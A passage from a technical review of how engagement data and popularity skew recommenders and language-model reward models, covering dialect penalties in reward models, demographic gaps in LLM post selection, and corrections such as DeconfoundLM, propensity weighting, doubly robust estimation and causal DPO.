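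They sorted the items by popularity into five equal-sized groups and averaged the absolute share gaps. The table gives the averages in percentage points.

| Items recommended | Films: conventional | Films: LLaMA | Games: conventional | Games: LLaMA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 9.0 |

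LLaMA's average gap for its top film pick was 0.104, or 10.4 points, compared with 0.024 for the conventional system. The four less popular groups all fell short of their historical shares, so the most popular fifth gained everything they lost. Because the five gaps add up to zero, that gain is half the sum of their sizes:

$$\frac{5\times 10.4}{2}\approx 26\text{ percentage points}$$

LLaMA did better than the conventional system on longer film lists but worse on game lists of every length. It gave popular games too many of its top picks but too few places on its longer lists, so the game results do not show a growing bias toward popular games. The step that matches the title the model wrote to actual games ignores popularity, so it fills long lists with obscure games that have similar names. The top pick is therefore a better guide to the language model's own tendencies.

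The average gap in top picks was smaller for genres. For films it was 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the conventional system. Such figures are small because they are averaged over many genres. Common genres tended to get more than their historical share, although some rare ones did too.

These results show amplification relative to past behaviour. A likely reason is that a recommender gives its best guess instead of a random draw, like the model that labels every ambiguous healthcare worker a nurse.

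The skew could come from the interactions used in fine-tuning or from what LLaMA had already learned in pre-training. To separate the two, Jiang, Bao and colleagues removed five film genres, including comedy, from the fine-tuning data and checked whether the model still recommended them. It occasionally did, for example suggesting the 1992 comedy *The Mighty Ducks*. Fine-tuning had supplied no comedies, so the model must have drawn on earlier knowledge. The test shows that pre-training contributes something, but not how many of the 26 points come from each source.

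Their main remedy during training was to reweight the examples. A group's weight is

$$W_g=\frac{\text{group's share of the histories}}{\text{group's share of the titles to predict}}$$

If popular films make up 40% of the histories but 50% of the titles the model learns to predict, each example with a popular film as its target gets a weight of 0.8. A film in several genres gets the average of those genres' weights.

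Reweighting by popularity reduced the average gap for top picks from 10.4 to 9.9 points for films and from 4.1 to 3.7 for games. Reweighting by genre cut the film gap by about a quarter and the game gap by 13%. Accuracy hardly changed. On lists of 20, however, the popularity gaps grew slightly, because the weights don't address the matching step. Reranking the finished lists to penalise over-recommended groups cut the popularity gap on lists of 20 games from 9.0 to 3.8 points but did not improve the top pick.

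Both remedies treat past interactions as the fair standard, so they would preserve any unfairness already in them.

### New items that resemble popular ones

A reward model has to score texts that nobody has clicked on yet, and recommenders have the same problem with new items. *On Inherited Popularity Bias in Cold-Start Item Recommendation* (Meehan and Pauwels, 2025) examines how three recommenders, none of them language models, make predictions for such items. Each learns to imitate an older recommender trained on user interactions, but uses an item's description, pictures or video, so it can also handle items without any history.

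Meehan and Pauwels held back a fifth of the items in three datasets, covering clothing, electronics and short videos, to treat as new. On electronics, a system called GoRec gave 27.6% of the places in users' top 20 to 50 of the 12,601 new items, while 1,326 items appeared in nobody's top 20. The favoured items often closely resembled older products among the most popular 1%. This resemblance predicted demand poorly, and some items that interested only a few users filled tens of thousands of places.

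A simpler method, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, spread its recommendations far more evenly than GoRec, so using content does not by itself produce so much concentration. On a measure of evenness where higher is better, the simpler method scored 0.43 on electronics, compared with 0.15 for GoRec. Its ranking accuracy was also slightly higher, although it found slightly fewer of the relevant items. The older recommender's influence could plausibly explain the difference, since the simpler method never imitates it.

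The systems represent each item as a vector, and longer vectors tend to rank highly for everyone. Meehan and Pauwels therefore moved every length closer to the average:

$$\text{new length}=\mu+\frac{\text{old length}-\mu}{1+\alpha}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average length for older items and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. On electronics, the correction raised GoRec's evenness from 0.15 to 0.33 and lowered its ranking accuracy by 5%. On clothing and videos, accuracy barely changed.

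A reward model trained on clicks could produce similar errors, scoring a new text too high if it resembles popular ones and too low if it resembles the work of a neglected group. This is an inference, since Meehan and Pauwels tested products and videos.

### Dialect and reward models

The closest test of how reward models treat a group's way of writing is *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025). It used 17 public reward models to compare African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with what the researchers call White Mainstream English.

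The researchers started with 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They then used software to rewrite the prompts and answers in African American Language (AAL). Ten rules changed the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and ten changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

The reward models preferred the better answer 78% of the time on average on the original texts. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on the rewritten texts. It fell for all 17 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. One model correctly preferred a refusal when a user asked in mainstream English for a partner's iPhone PIN. After the rewriting, it preferred the answer "1234".

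All 17 models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English than to the same answers in AAL. The average difference ranged from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The preference persisted when the prompt was in AAL, so tuning on these rewards would push a chatbot to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English. Some users may want that, as Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

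Human-written texts gave a less consistent result. On 2,365 pairs of posts and transcribed speech, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. Part of the penalty on the rewritten texts may therefore come from unnatural spelling, such as "deh owner of deh device". AAL-speaking students rated the naturalness of texts changed by the spelling rules at 3.01 out of 5. But the human-written pairs are also an imperfect check, because they have no prompts and don't look much like chatbot answers. Testing equally odd misspellings that belong to no dialect would show how much of the penalty comes from spelling alone.

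These reward models learned from preference datasets, in which annotators typically choose between two answers, not from a platform's engagement logs. Some of the datasets are mixtures that the paper does not break down, and the training data for four models is not public. Mire and colleagues suggest that the accuracy drop comes partly from a shortage of AAL in the training data. A dialect classifier gave the public datasets average AAL scores of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for the human-written AAL texts. This shortage is a different cause of bias from low exposure on a platform, which can make a dialect a marker of low reward in an engagement log.

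### Language models that choose posts

Some social networks now use language models to choose which posts people see. In *Polarization by Default* (April 2026), Pagan, Barrie and colleagues measured whose posts such models select. They gave models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 100 posts at a time and asked for the best ten. They ran 5,400 trials with posts from Twitter/X, Bluesky and Reddit, using prompts that asked for different kinds of posts, such as popular, engaging or informative ones. The models saw only the text, without likes or author names.

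The researchers could estimate authors' demographics only on Twitter/X, where political leaning gave the clearest result. Left-leaning authors' share of the selected posts was 9 percentage points higher than their share of the pool. Gender differences were small and inconsistent. Claude, Anthropic's model, under-represented women by about 4 points, while OpenAI's and Google's models over-represented them by 1 to 2 points.

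The results on minority status are too uncertain to interpret. Two other language models had inferred each author's status from a profile and posts, and the researchers recorded it as unknown unless both agreed. As a result, 48.4% of the pool had unknown status and only 5% had a minority label. Authors with a minority label kept their share, those with a non-minority label lost 6.4 points, and the unknown category gained about as much. Whether minorities gained overall depends on how many authors with unknown status belonged to them.

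Inferring demographics from text can also be circular, because the words that suggest an author is a woman may themselves affect the ranking. A follow-up in November, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem by using 10,000 posts by 1,000 Twitter/X users who reported their own characteristics in a survey.

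Given only the text, all three models under-represented Black authors by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Black people made up 8.6% of the authors, so a shortfall of 2 points means they were selected roughly a quarter less often than expected, assuming they wrote a proportionate share of the posts. The share of authors aged 65 and over rose by 3.5 points, and the share aged 25 to 34 fell by 2.7.

Subject matter explains part of the age gap. The models strongly favored posts about news and social issues, which made up 48.7% of posts by the oldest authors and 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Across all the characteristics, the statistically significant differences shrank by a median of 33% when the researchers controlled for topic, length, tone and other features of the text. After these controls, the shortfall for Black authors remained significant only with Claude. The sample included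 86 Black authors, so a few people's habits could have affected the result.

The researchers also showed the models each post's likes and reposts and each author's follower count. Selected posts then had an average of 7.8 likes, up from 2.8, and most demographic gaps widened. Adding the authors' survey answers changed little. The highest income group's advantage grew from 3.7 points with text alone to 6.8 with all this information, while the shortfall for Black authors grew only slightly, from 2.1 to 2.4. Older authors lost part of their advantage once the models saw engagement.

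The source of the demographic skew also depended on the kind of posts the researchers asked for. When they asked for posts that would generate engagement, the text accounted for 29% of the total skew, and the engagement and account data for 58%. When they asked for controversial posts, the text accounted for 72%, and the engagement and account data for 15%.

This is the best evidence so far that existing engagement can widen demographic gaps in a language model's choices. But the experiment put the likes in the prompt and did not fine-tune the models on them. New instructions can stop like counts in a prompt from affecting a model's choices, but a preference learned in training remains even when the counts are gone. The experiment also had no personalisation or repeated rounds, and all three companies have since released newer models.

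### Biased labels and real clicks

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preference labels with a gender bias. Standard reward models, which produce a score without showing what it is based on, largely reproduced that bias.

They also built a reward from separately scored behaviours, such as accuracy or overstated certainty. This reward passed much less of the gender bias to the tuned model because it can reward only the behaviours on its list. The experiment shows a demographic skew passing from labels through a reward to a language model. It does not show that ordinary clicks contain a skew of that kind or size, because the bias was in preference judgments, not in reactions on a live site.

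In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on real click data from Upworthy's headline experiments and tested it on later experiments. The tuned model picked the more-clicked headline in 86.5% of 2,892 pairs with clearly different click rates, and a second training method reached 87.4%. The untuned model was right 53.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, was right 72.1% of the time. Learning from engagement can give a small model information that a larger one lacks.

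Upworthy's records contain no information about readers, so researchers cannot tell from them whether the headlines that won overall appealed equally to women and men, or to different racial groups. Jung and An also did not test how the model's predictions vary for headlines that mention particular groups. Researchers could do this with the same data by changing the group named in a headline, comparing the predicted clicks, and checking the differences against real experiments whose headlines varied in the same way. The model only predicts which headline will win, so a full test would also have to use its predictions to tune a model that writes headlines.

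*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (November 2025) uses DPO to tune separate models on toxicity ratings from different demographic groups. Comparing these models can show whether it matters whose judgments a model learns from. However, the study uses the same number of ratings from each group, which removes the imbalance that lets a majority dominate clicks on a live site.

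### The missing demographic test

No study described here both tunes a language model on real engagement and measures what happens to demographic groups.

| Test | Source of the preference | Groups compared | Language model tuned on real engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and game recommendations | Users' histories | Popularity levels and genres | Yes |
| New products and videos | Older recommenders | Individual items | No |
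| Dialect in reward models | Preference datasets | AAL and mainstream English | Not on platform logs |
| Selection of posts | Text, then visible likes and followers | Nine author characteristics | No |
| Gender-biased labels | Biased preference judgments | Gender | No |
| Headline prediction | Clicks in experiments | None | Yes |

Loghmani warns about structural biases, but the paper's experiments measure headlines, greetings and sports teams rather than demographic groups. The closest comparison is in the simulation with invented scores, which counted how many of 3,000 generated headlines named teams from each of three regions. After supervised fine-tuning, the counts were 147, 579 and 613. They were 186, 809 and 1,190 after reinforcement learning on scores that mixed a headline's sentiment with team popularity, and 121, 395 and 466 when the reward depended only on sentiment and random noise.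 Popularity can therefore raise some groups' share of a model's output much more than others', at least when researchers build the popularity effect into the reward.

The claim that engagement data amplifies demographic bias in tuned models thus combines several steps that different researchers tested separately. Each step is plausible, but the results cannot simply be added up. For example, a reward model that reads only the text could not learn the gender bias in the Mathematics Stack Exchange experiment, because the randomly assigned usernames left no trace in the questions. Such a model can learn a bias against a group of authors only if their texts differ recognisably from other people's, perhaps in dialect or topic. The post-selection study found such differences by age but did not measure how a reward model would learn from them. Skews can also cancel out, as better placement and readers'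 prejudice did in the example of ads with minority names.

A direct test would start with an engagement log for texts whose writers had reported their own demographics, and with independent ratings of the texts' quality. Researchers would tune one set of models on the real engagement figures and another on the same texts with the figures shuffled. The shuffled set would be a control, which the Monday experiment lacked, and would show how much of any change came from the tuning method alone. Researchers could then compare the first set's output with the log and the quality ratings to see whether the models had copied, amplified or reduced the original skew.

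Much of the material for such a test exists. Ghosh and colleagues linked likes and retweets to Twitter users' demographics, and Jung and An's method could learn from such counts. Getting access to the material is harder. For example, the ethics approval for the November study of post selection does not allow the researchers to publish its survey data, which link people's answers to their posts.

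## Ways to remove popularity from the reward

A company can correct its reward before a direct demographic test has been done. If it can estimate how much a text's circumstances added to its engagement, it can subtract that amount before training the reward model. Soft Preference Learning corrects only the tuning step, which would leave the mistake in the reward.

### Estimating the popularity effect and subtracting it

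Loghmani proposes a method called DeconfoundLM, which uses the earlier split of recorded engagement $u$ into the text's own effect $g$, the popularity effect $h$ and noise $\varepsilon$. The company first estimates $h$ and then subtracts the estimate from each text's recorded engagement:

$$\tilde u_i=u_i-\hat h(c_i)\approx g(y_i)+\varepsilon_i$$

Finally, DeconfoundLM trains the reward model on $\tilde u$ and tunes the language model as usual. It removes a confounder's effect from the engagement figures, whereas adversarial reward modeling is meant to hide the confounder from the reward model.

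Estimating $h$ is the hard part. Popular and unpopular texts may differ in quality, so comparing their engagement does not isolate the effect of popularity. Loghmani's experiments use an instrumental variable, which is something that changes popularity but has no other connection to engagement. It has to meet three conditions:

- It changes the circumstance in question, such as a text's slot on the page.
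- It is unrelated to the quality of the texts and to other causes of engagement.
- It affects engagement only through that circumstance.

Suppose $h(c)=\gamma s$, where $s$ is 1 if a text has the prominent slot and $\gamma$ is the slot's effect. For an instrument $z$, the covariance with engagement is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)=\mathrm{Cov}(z,g)+\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)+\mathrm{Cov}(z,\varepsilon)$$

The conditions make the first and last terms zero, so

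$$\gamma=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z,u)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z,s)}$$

In the earlier slot example, texts that named group A had the prominent slot 70% of the time and other texts had it 30% of the time. If there are equal numbers of both, half of all texts have the slot. Suppose the site opens extra prominent slots on randomly chosen days, which raises that share to 70%, and the average click rate rises from 4.0% to 4.4%. The slot's effect is then 0.4/0.2, or 2 percentage points. On ordinary days, texts naming A have a click rate of 4.4%, and subtracting the slot's contribution of 0.7 × 2 points leaves 3%. Other texts have a rate of 3.6%, and subtracting 0.3 × 2 points also leaves 3%, so texts naming A no longer have a false advantage.

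Few sites have such a convenient instrument. Public holidays, for example, would be a poor one because they change who is browsing as well as how many people see a text. *IV Co-Scientist* describes a system of language-model agents that propose, criticise and refine instruments. The paper tests whether language models can recover well-established instruments and avoid discredited ones. Such a system can suggest candidates, but researchers usually cannot prove from the data alone that an instrument affects engagement only through popularity.

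### The headline simulation

Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM in the headline simulation mentioned earlier, which uses invented engagement scores because the true effect of popularity in real logs is unknown. The task was to write headlines for sports articles from MIND, a collection of Microsoft news data. Sentiment, meaning how positive a headline sounds, stood in for quality. The engagement score was

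$$u=s(y)+0.1\,p+\nu$$

Here $s(y)$ is the headline's sentiment according to a classifier, $p$ is popularity and $\nu$ is noise. Popularity was 1 for a headline that mentioned a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team and 3 for an East Coast team, plus separate noise. Mentioning an East Coast team therefore added 0.3 to the score, while a West Coast team added 0.1.

Loghmani fine-tuned SmolLM2-Instruct, the small model from the "Happy Monday!" experiment, on 20,000 articles, trained reward models on 10,000 more, and used another 10,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines and how many mentioned teams from each region. Results after reinforcement learning are averages over five runs.

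| Training | Sentiment | West Coast | Central | East Coast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (untuned model) | 0.450 | 177 | 726 | 696 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.476 | 147 | 579 | 613 |
| Reward: sentiment only | 0.917 | 103 | 365 | 430 |
| Reward: sentiment and noise | 0.881 | 121 | 395 | 466 |
| Reward: raw engagement score | 0.727 | 186 | 809 | 1,190 |
| Raw score, with popularity as input text | 0.802 | 148 | 509 | 544 |
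| Raw score, with popularity as an input number | 0.822 | 128 | 440 | 499 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 138 | 471 | 531 |

Training on the raw score produced 1,190 East Coast mentions, and DeconfoundLM reduced that to 531. This is below the 613 before reinforcement learning, but DeconfoundLM did not overcorrect, because rewards with no popularity in them made team names even rarer.

Counts alone can mislead here, because tuning on the raw score raised the number of headlines for West Coast teams from 147 to 186 but lowered their share of all regional mentions from 11% to 8.5%. With DeconfoundLM, they had 138 headlines but a 12% share. The East Coast share rose from 46% to 54% with the raw score and to 47% with DeconfoundLM.

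In this setting, giving the reward model the popularity figure as an extra input worked almost as well as subtraction. The difference between the two sentiment values, 0.822 and 0.842, is too small to be meaningful given standard errors of 0.040 and 0.021.

Loghmani then made the problem harder by tying popularity to sentiment, on the reasoning that sad events may attract a larger audience. If $t$ is the 1, 2 or 3 points for the team's region and $\epsilon$ is noise, popularity became

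$$p=t-10.5\,s(y)+\epsilon$$

Substituting this into the engagement score gives

$$u=s(y)+0.1\big[t-10.5\,s(y)+\epsilon\big]+\nu=-0.05\,s(y)+0.1\,t+0.1\,\epsilon+\nu$$

The net weight on sentiment is 1 − 1.05, or −0.05, so a more positive headline now gets a slightly lower score. The next table adds the correlation between each reward model's scores and sentiment on validation data.

| Reward in the harder setting | Correlation with sentiment | Sentiment | West Coast | Central | East Coast |
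|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw engagement score | −0.06 | 0.493 | 125 | 493 | 1,119 |
| Raw score, with popularity as input text | −0.31 | 0.494 | 194 | 756 | 845 |
| Raw score, with popularity as an input number | −0.36 | 0.521 | 192 | 718 | 808 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.80 | 0.850 | 126 | 433 | 490 |

Subtracting the popularity effect works because $u-0.1p$ equals $s(y)+\nu$ in both settings, so sentiment has a weight of 1 again. The reward model's correlation with sentiment was 0.80 in each case, about the same as for a reward model trained on sentiment and noise.

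Supplying popularity as an input should also work in principle, since a reward model that receives both the headline and $p$ could learn that sentiment has a weight of 1 and popularity a weight of 0.1. In the simulation, it clearly failed to improve sentiment, probably because the model had to separate two effects that almost cancel, using 10,000 examples in which popularity already predicts much of the sentiment. The simulation did not test this explanation. It is unclear whether East Coast mentions really rose under the raw score, because the figure of 1,119 has a standard error of 421.

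The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of the popularity effect. With an estimate of $\hat\gamma$ instead of 0.1, the weight on sentiment after subtraction would be

$$-0.05+10.5\,\hat\gamma$$

If the estimate were 0.05, half the true value, the weight would be only 0.475. An estimate of 0.2 would make an East Coast mention subtract 0.3 points instead of adding 0.3, so the correction would introduce a bias against popular teams.

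A simple regression of engagement on popularity would do badly, because it gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}=0.1-10.5\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}$$

Suppose sentiment has a variance of 0.1, and team region and noise add 1.5 to the variance of popularity. The regression would then estimate an effect of about 0.016, less than a fifth of the true 0.1. An instrument could avoid this error, and the team's region would qualify as one if it were unrelated to sentiment. But Loghmani does not name the instrument used, so it is hard to judge how easily a company could find an equivalent.

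In a later version for a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, Loghmani reports that DeconfoundLM's objective score in the harder setting was over 16% higher than those of ODIN and other methods. ODIN separates known false cues, such as length, from the reward.

### Is popularity really a confounder here?

In this simulation, the headline affects popularity, which then affects engagement. Popularity is therefore a mediator rather than a confounder.

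A randomised experiment would not remove that effect. If a coin toss decided whether a headline mentioned an East Coast team, the mention would still add 0.3 to the simulated score. Similarly, making a headline more positive in the harder setting lowers its score. A model tuned on the raw score is therefore responding to true causes of engagement, though not the ones Loghmani wanted to reward.

A more realistic version would make popularity a property of the article. Popularity would then be a confounder, because an article's subject affects both which team the headline names and how many people are interested. But rewriting the headline would not change the article's popularity, so comparing two headlines for the same article would remove its effect without an instrumental variable.

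The simulation therefore shows that subtraction can remove a specified causal path that developers do not want to reward. It is weaker evidence that subtraction can remove real confounding. Removing an unwanted path is still useful for fairness, because a company could also subtract the effect of audience prejudice if an experiment had measured it. Whether to do so depends on which causal paths the company considers acceptable, as discussed earlier.

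To use DeconfoundLM, a company has to record the relevant circumstance for every text and find a valid instrument. The method also assumes that popularity adds to engagement rather than multiplying it, so the assumption fails if position multiplies clicks. Training the reward models takes little computing time. In the simulation, each took about 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 2 to 3 hours for reinforcement learning.

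Subtraction could help a disadvantaged group whose texts had worse slots or posting times, though this is untested. It cannot correct for a circumstance that nobody recorded, and it may hide differences among readers. In Loghmani's example, a health message makes most patients more likely to take their medicine but works badly for one subgroup. Loghmani recommends including recipients' characteristics in the model.

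### Weighting clicks by the chance of exposure

Inverse propensity weighting changes how much each reaction counts without changing the engagement figures. It gives each click a weight of 1 divided by the propensity, which is the probability that a particular user sees a particular text. Huang and colleagues explain that the aim is to estimate what the log would contain if every item had the same chance of being seen.

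In the earlier list example, 80% of users looked at one item and 8% clicked it, while 30% looked at the other and 3% clicked it. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked at the item gives 10% for both. This correction would help a group whose texts usually appear low on the page, and it suits cases where the effect of position on clicks is multiplicative.

When exposure differs between audiences, however, weighting can widen a group's disadvantage. Suppose the invented site has 8,000 majority users and 2,000 minority users, who click at the same rates as before (6% for their preferred topic and 2% for the other). The site shows a text about topic A to 90% of majority users and 10% of minority users, and reverses these percentages for a text about topic B.

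| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Majority users who saw it | 7,200 | 800 |
| Minority users who saw it | 200 | 1,800 |
| Clicks | 436 | 124 |
| Click rate | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Weighted clicks | 520 | 280 |
| Weighted click rate | 5.2% | 2.8% |

B got 16 clicks from majority users, weighted 10 each, and 108 from minority users, weighted about 1.1 each. The weighted total is 280 clicks per 10,000 users, which is the number the text would get if everyone saw it.

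If a company trains on every click, weighting gives B more influence by raising its share of clicks from 22% to 35%. But if the company trains on click rates, weighting increases B's deficit from 1.1 percentage points to 2.4, because the site had mostly shown B to people who liked it. Counting the two groups equally would give both topics a rate of 4%. That might be fairer, but it is a decision about whose preferences matter, not a correction for exposure.

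Weighting is also least reliable where exposure was lowest. If only 1% of majority users had seen the text about B, the site would expect fewer than two clicks from them, each with a weight of 100. The standard error of B's weighted rate would be about 1.3 percentage points, nearly half the rate. If no majority users had seen the text, the site could not use weighting to learn what they thought of it.

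The company has to log every display and its probability, including displays that got no click. It may also need to show some texts at random to keep all the probabilities above zero, which reduces clicks in the short term. Weighting by exposure has a different purpose from reweighting by item group, which aims to match past engagement.

Huang and colleagues add that because exposure changes over time, fixed weights may count new items too heavily and trending items too little. Their method updates the probabilities over time without requiring exposure logs. It creates alternatives to each recorded interaction by substituting a similar item or a different time, then uses them to estimate what the site probably showed.

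This method assumes that services tend to show similar items together. If a site promotes mainstream posts but not similar posts by a neglected group, the method could overestimate how often that group's posts were shown and give clicks on them too little weight.

### Combining weights with predictions

A company may also want to estimate how readers would respond to a new language model without testing it live. In their 2024 paper on human preferences as a causal problem, Lin and colleagues adapt propensity weighting for this purpose. They start with texts that an experimenter has assigned to readers at random, as often happens in crowdsourced annotation, and estimate the new model's average outcome as

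$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the reader's response to text $y_i$, $q(y_i)$ is the probability that the experiment assigned the text, and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the new model would write it. The estimate gives more weight to texts that are more probable under the new model than they were in the experiment. Causal preference optimization tunes the language model to increase this estimate.

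Suppose the experiment assigns two texts equally often, and they get average ratings of 0.8 and 0.4. A new model would write the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, so the weights are 1.8 and 0.2. The estimated rating is

$$\frac{1.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.4}{2}=0.76$$

This estimate is noisy when some weights are large. Doubly robust estimation can reduce the noise by adding a model $\hat g$ that predicts readers' responses and can learn from a large ordinary log:

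$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\big[u_i-\hat g(y_i)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\hat g(y)\big]$$

The second term is the average predicted response to the new model's texts. The first term corrects errors in those predictions using data from the experiment. The estimate is unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are right, so statisticians call it doubly robust.

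Suppose confounding has reversed the predictions, so that $\hat g$ gives 0.4 for the first text and 0.8 for the second. The average prediction is then 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.44. The correction is

$$\frac{1.8\times(0.8-0.4)+0.2\times(0.4-0.8)}{2}=0.32$$

Adding the two gives 0.76 again, the right answer.

Lin and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2 7B, using short texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong. Readers had rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they thought the United States should support Hong Kong. To corrupt the outcome model, they reversed the sign of every rating in its training data, so that 60 became −60. A method that relied only on predicted outcomes, much as ordinary tuning relies on a reward model, did significantly worse than with correct ratings. The doubly robust method did not get worse, because it still had the correct experimental data.

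The doubly robust method improved slightly with the corrupted predictions, which the researchers could not explain. Reversing every rating is also a cruder error than the confounding in a typical log. The judge was GPT-4, whose agreement with human annotators was only 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human annotators agreed with one another even less, at 0.17, so preferences between these texts were noisy whoever judged them.

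With uncorrupted data, adding predictions did not always help. The doubly robust method beat both the outcome-only method and plain fine-tuning at writing less hateful comments, but weighting alone did better on the Hong Kong texts, probably because the ratings were hard to predict. The implementation used estimated assignment probabilities instead of the known ones because the estimates worked better in practice, which weakens the theoretical guarantee.

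The main drawback is that this method needs a randomised dataset, although a small one can correct a model trained on a much larger log. The experiment must include the kinds of text the new model might write. Randomising exposure can remove a disadvantage that exposure caused, but if the readers are mostly from the majority or are prejudiced, their ratings will still bias the reward.

### Causal DPO

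If a company cannot randomise but has recorded the confounder, it can compare texts within each context and then average the results. Statisticians call this backdoor adjustment. In Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, the adjusted preference is

$$P\big(y_1\succ y_2\mid \mathrm{do}(x,y_1,y_2)\big)=\sum_c P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,c)\,P(c)$$

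The "do" means someone sets the prompt and answers regardless of the context $c$. Suppose a formal answer beats an informal one 80% of the time on an academic forum and 40% of the time on a casual one. If 90% of the logged comparisons come from the academic forum, the formal answer's overall win rate is 76%. Weighting the two forums equally lowers it to 60%.

Causal DPO builds this average into training. For each pair of answers, it inserts different contexts into the prompt, calculates the usual DPO loss for each and averages the losses. Le and colleagues tested it on about 385,000 comparisons of Reddit comments from 18 communities, with preferences based on votes. They also tested it on a dataset from Anthropic in which the context was whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness.

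Across three small models, accuracy on unseen pairs rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on the Reddit data and by 1 to 3 points on Anthropic's. Another language model also compared the tuned models' answers with the preferred answers in the datasets. In that test, the gains over DPO were 0.5 to 2.2 points on the Reddit data. On Anthropic's data, two models improved and the largest model did slightly worse.

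These gains are uncertain. Every reported accuracy is a multiple of 1/256, which suggests that each test used only 256 pairs. The standard error of each accuracy would then be about 3 points. The unseen pairs also came from the same communities as the training data, so higher accuracy does not show that the method removed confounding.

A more basic problem with the training procedure is that the adjustment requires each community's preference between the same two answers, but the Reddit data contain only the votes of the community where the answers appeared. When the algorithm inserts another community's name, it still keeps the original community's winner. This teaches the model to prefer the same answer whichever community is named, which may make it more robust but does not show what the other communities prefer.

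Causal DPO needs a record of every important confounder. Community names do not show when a comment appeared or how many people saw it, and both affect votes. The method also needs more computation as the number of contexts grows. It takes twice the usual amount for the two contexts in Anthropic's data and 18 times the usual amount for all the Reddit communities. Le and colleagues reduced the computation by sampling four communities at a time.

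Giving communities equal weight could, in principle, stop a large one from dominating a small one. This would help a disadvantaged group only if the data included that group's own judgments, which the current procedure does not provide for most pairs.

### A small experiment and replayed outputs

When users of a service choose among several language models, people who like concise answers may choose a concise model and rate it highly, so its average rating in the log does not show how well it would serve everyone. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show that a small randomised experiment can remove the need for assumptions about how users in the log chose their models.

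Their design separates what a model would write from how people would rate it. A simulator replays each model on stored prompts to find out what it would write. In a small experiment, the service assigns models to users at random and records their ratings. For prompt $x$ and model $a$, the expected rating is

$$q(x,a)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is an answer from the simulator and $r^*(x,m)$ is the average rating such an answer gets in the experiment. Averaging $q$ over prompts gives the model's overall value.

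The proof relies on random assignment, which makes the model each user gets unrelated to their tastes. If the answer depends only on the prompt and the model, it is also unrelated to taste among users who give the same prompt. The experimental ratings therefore reflect the whole population instead of the people who chose a particular model.

For example, suppose half of users rate concise answers 0.9 and detailed ones 0.5, while the other half rate concise answers 0.3 and detailed ones 0.9. Model A writes concise answers 80% of the time and model B 30% of the time. If the first half of users choose A and the second half choose B, the log and the experiment give opposite rankings.

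| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average rating in the log | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Average rating if everyone used the model | 0.62 | 0.67 |

In the experiment, concise answers average 0.6 and detailed ones 0.7. Weighting these averages by the shares of concise and detailed answers in the replay gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62 for A and 0.67 for B. The comparison is correct without the log, but the log can reduce the random error from having few experimental ratings.

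Jin and Syrgkanis compared six ways of using the log. One test was to recommend the best of 20 models for summarising each news article. The table shows regret, the average loss in quality from not recommending the best model.

| Log records | Experimental ratings | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
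| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 experimental ratings, but with 200, the experiment alone did about as well. Small gaps may be due to chance, since the experiment-only method uses no log records, yet its regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 in one row and 0.0140 in the other.

Across 48 settings of the summarising test, the method with the best average rank pooled the log with the experiment and used the experimental ratings to decide how much weight to give the log. No method was best everywhere. On a coding task, the ranking of methods changed when the reward gave more weight to whether a program fix worked and less to features such as its size. The researchers constructed the logs and experiments in both tests by resampling real answers, so the method still needs a trial on a live service.

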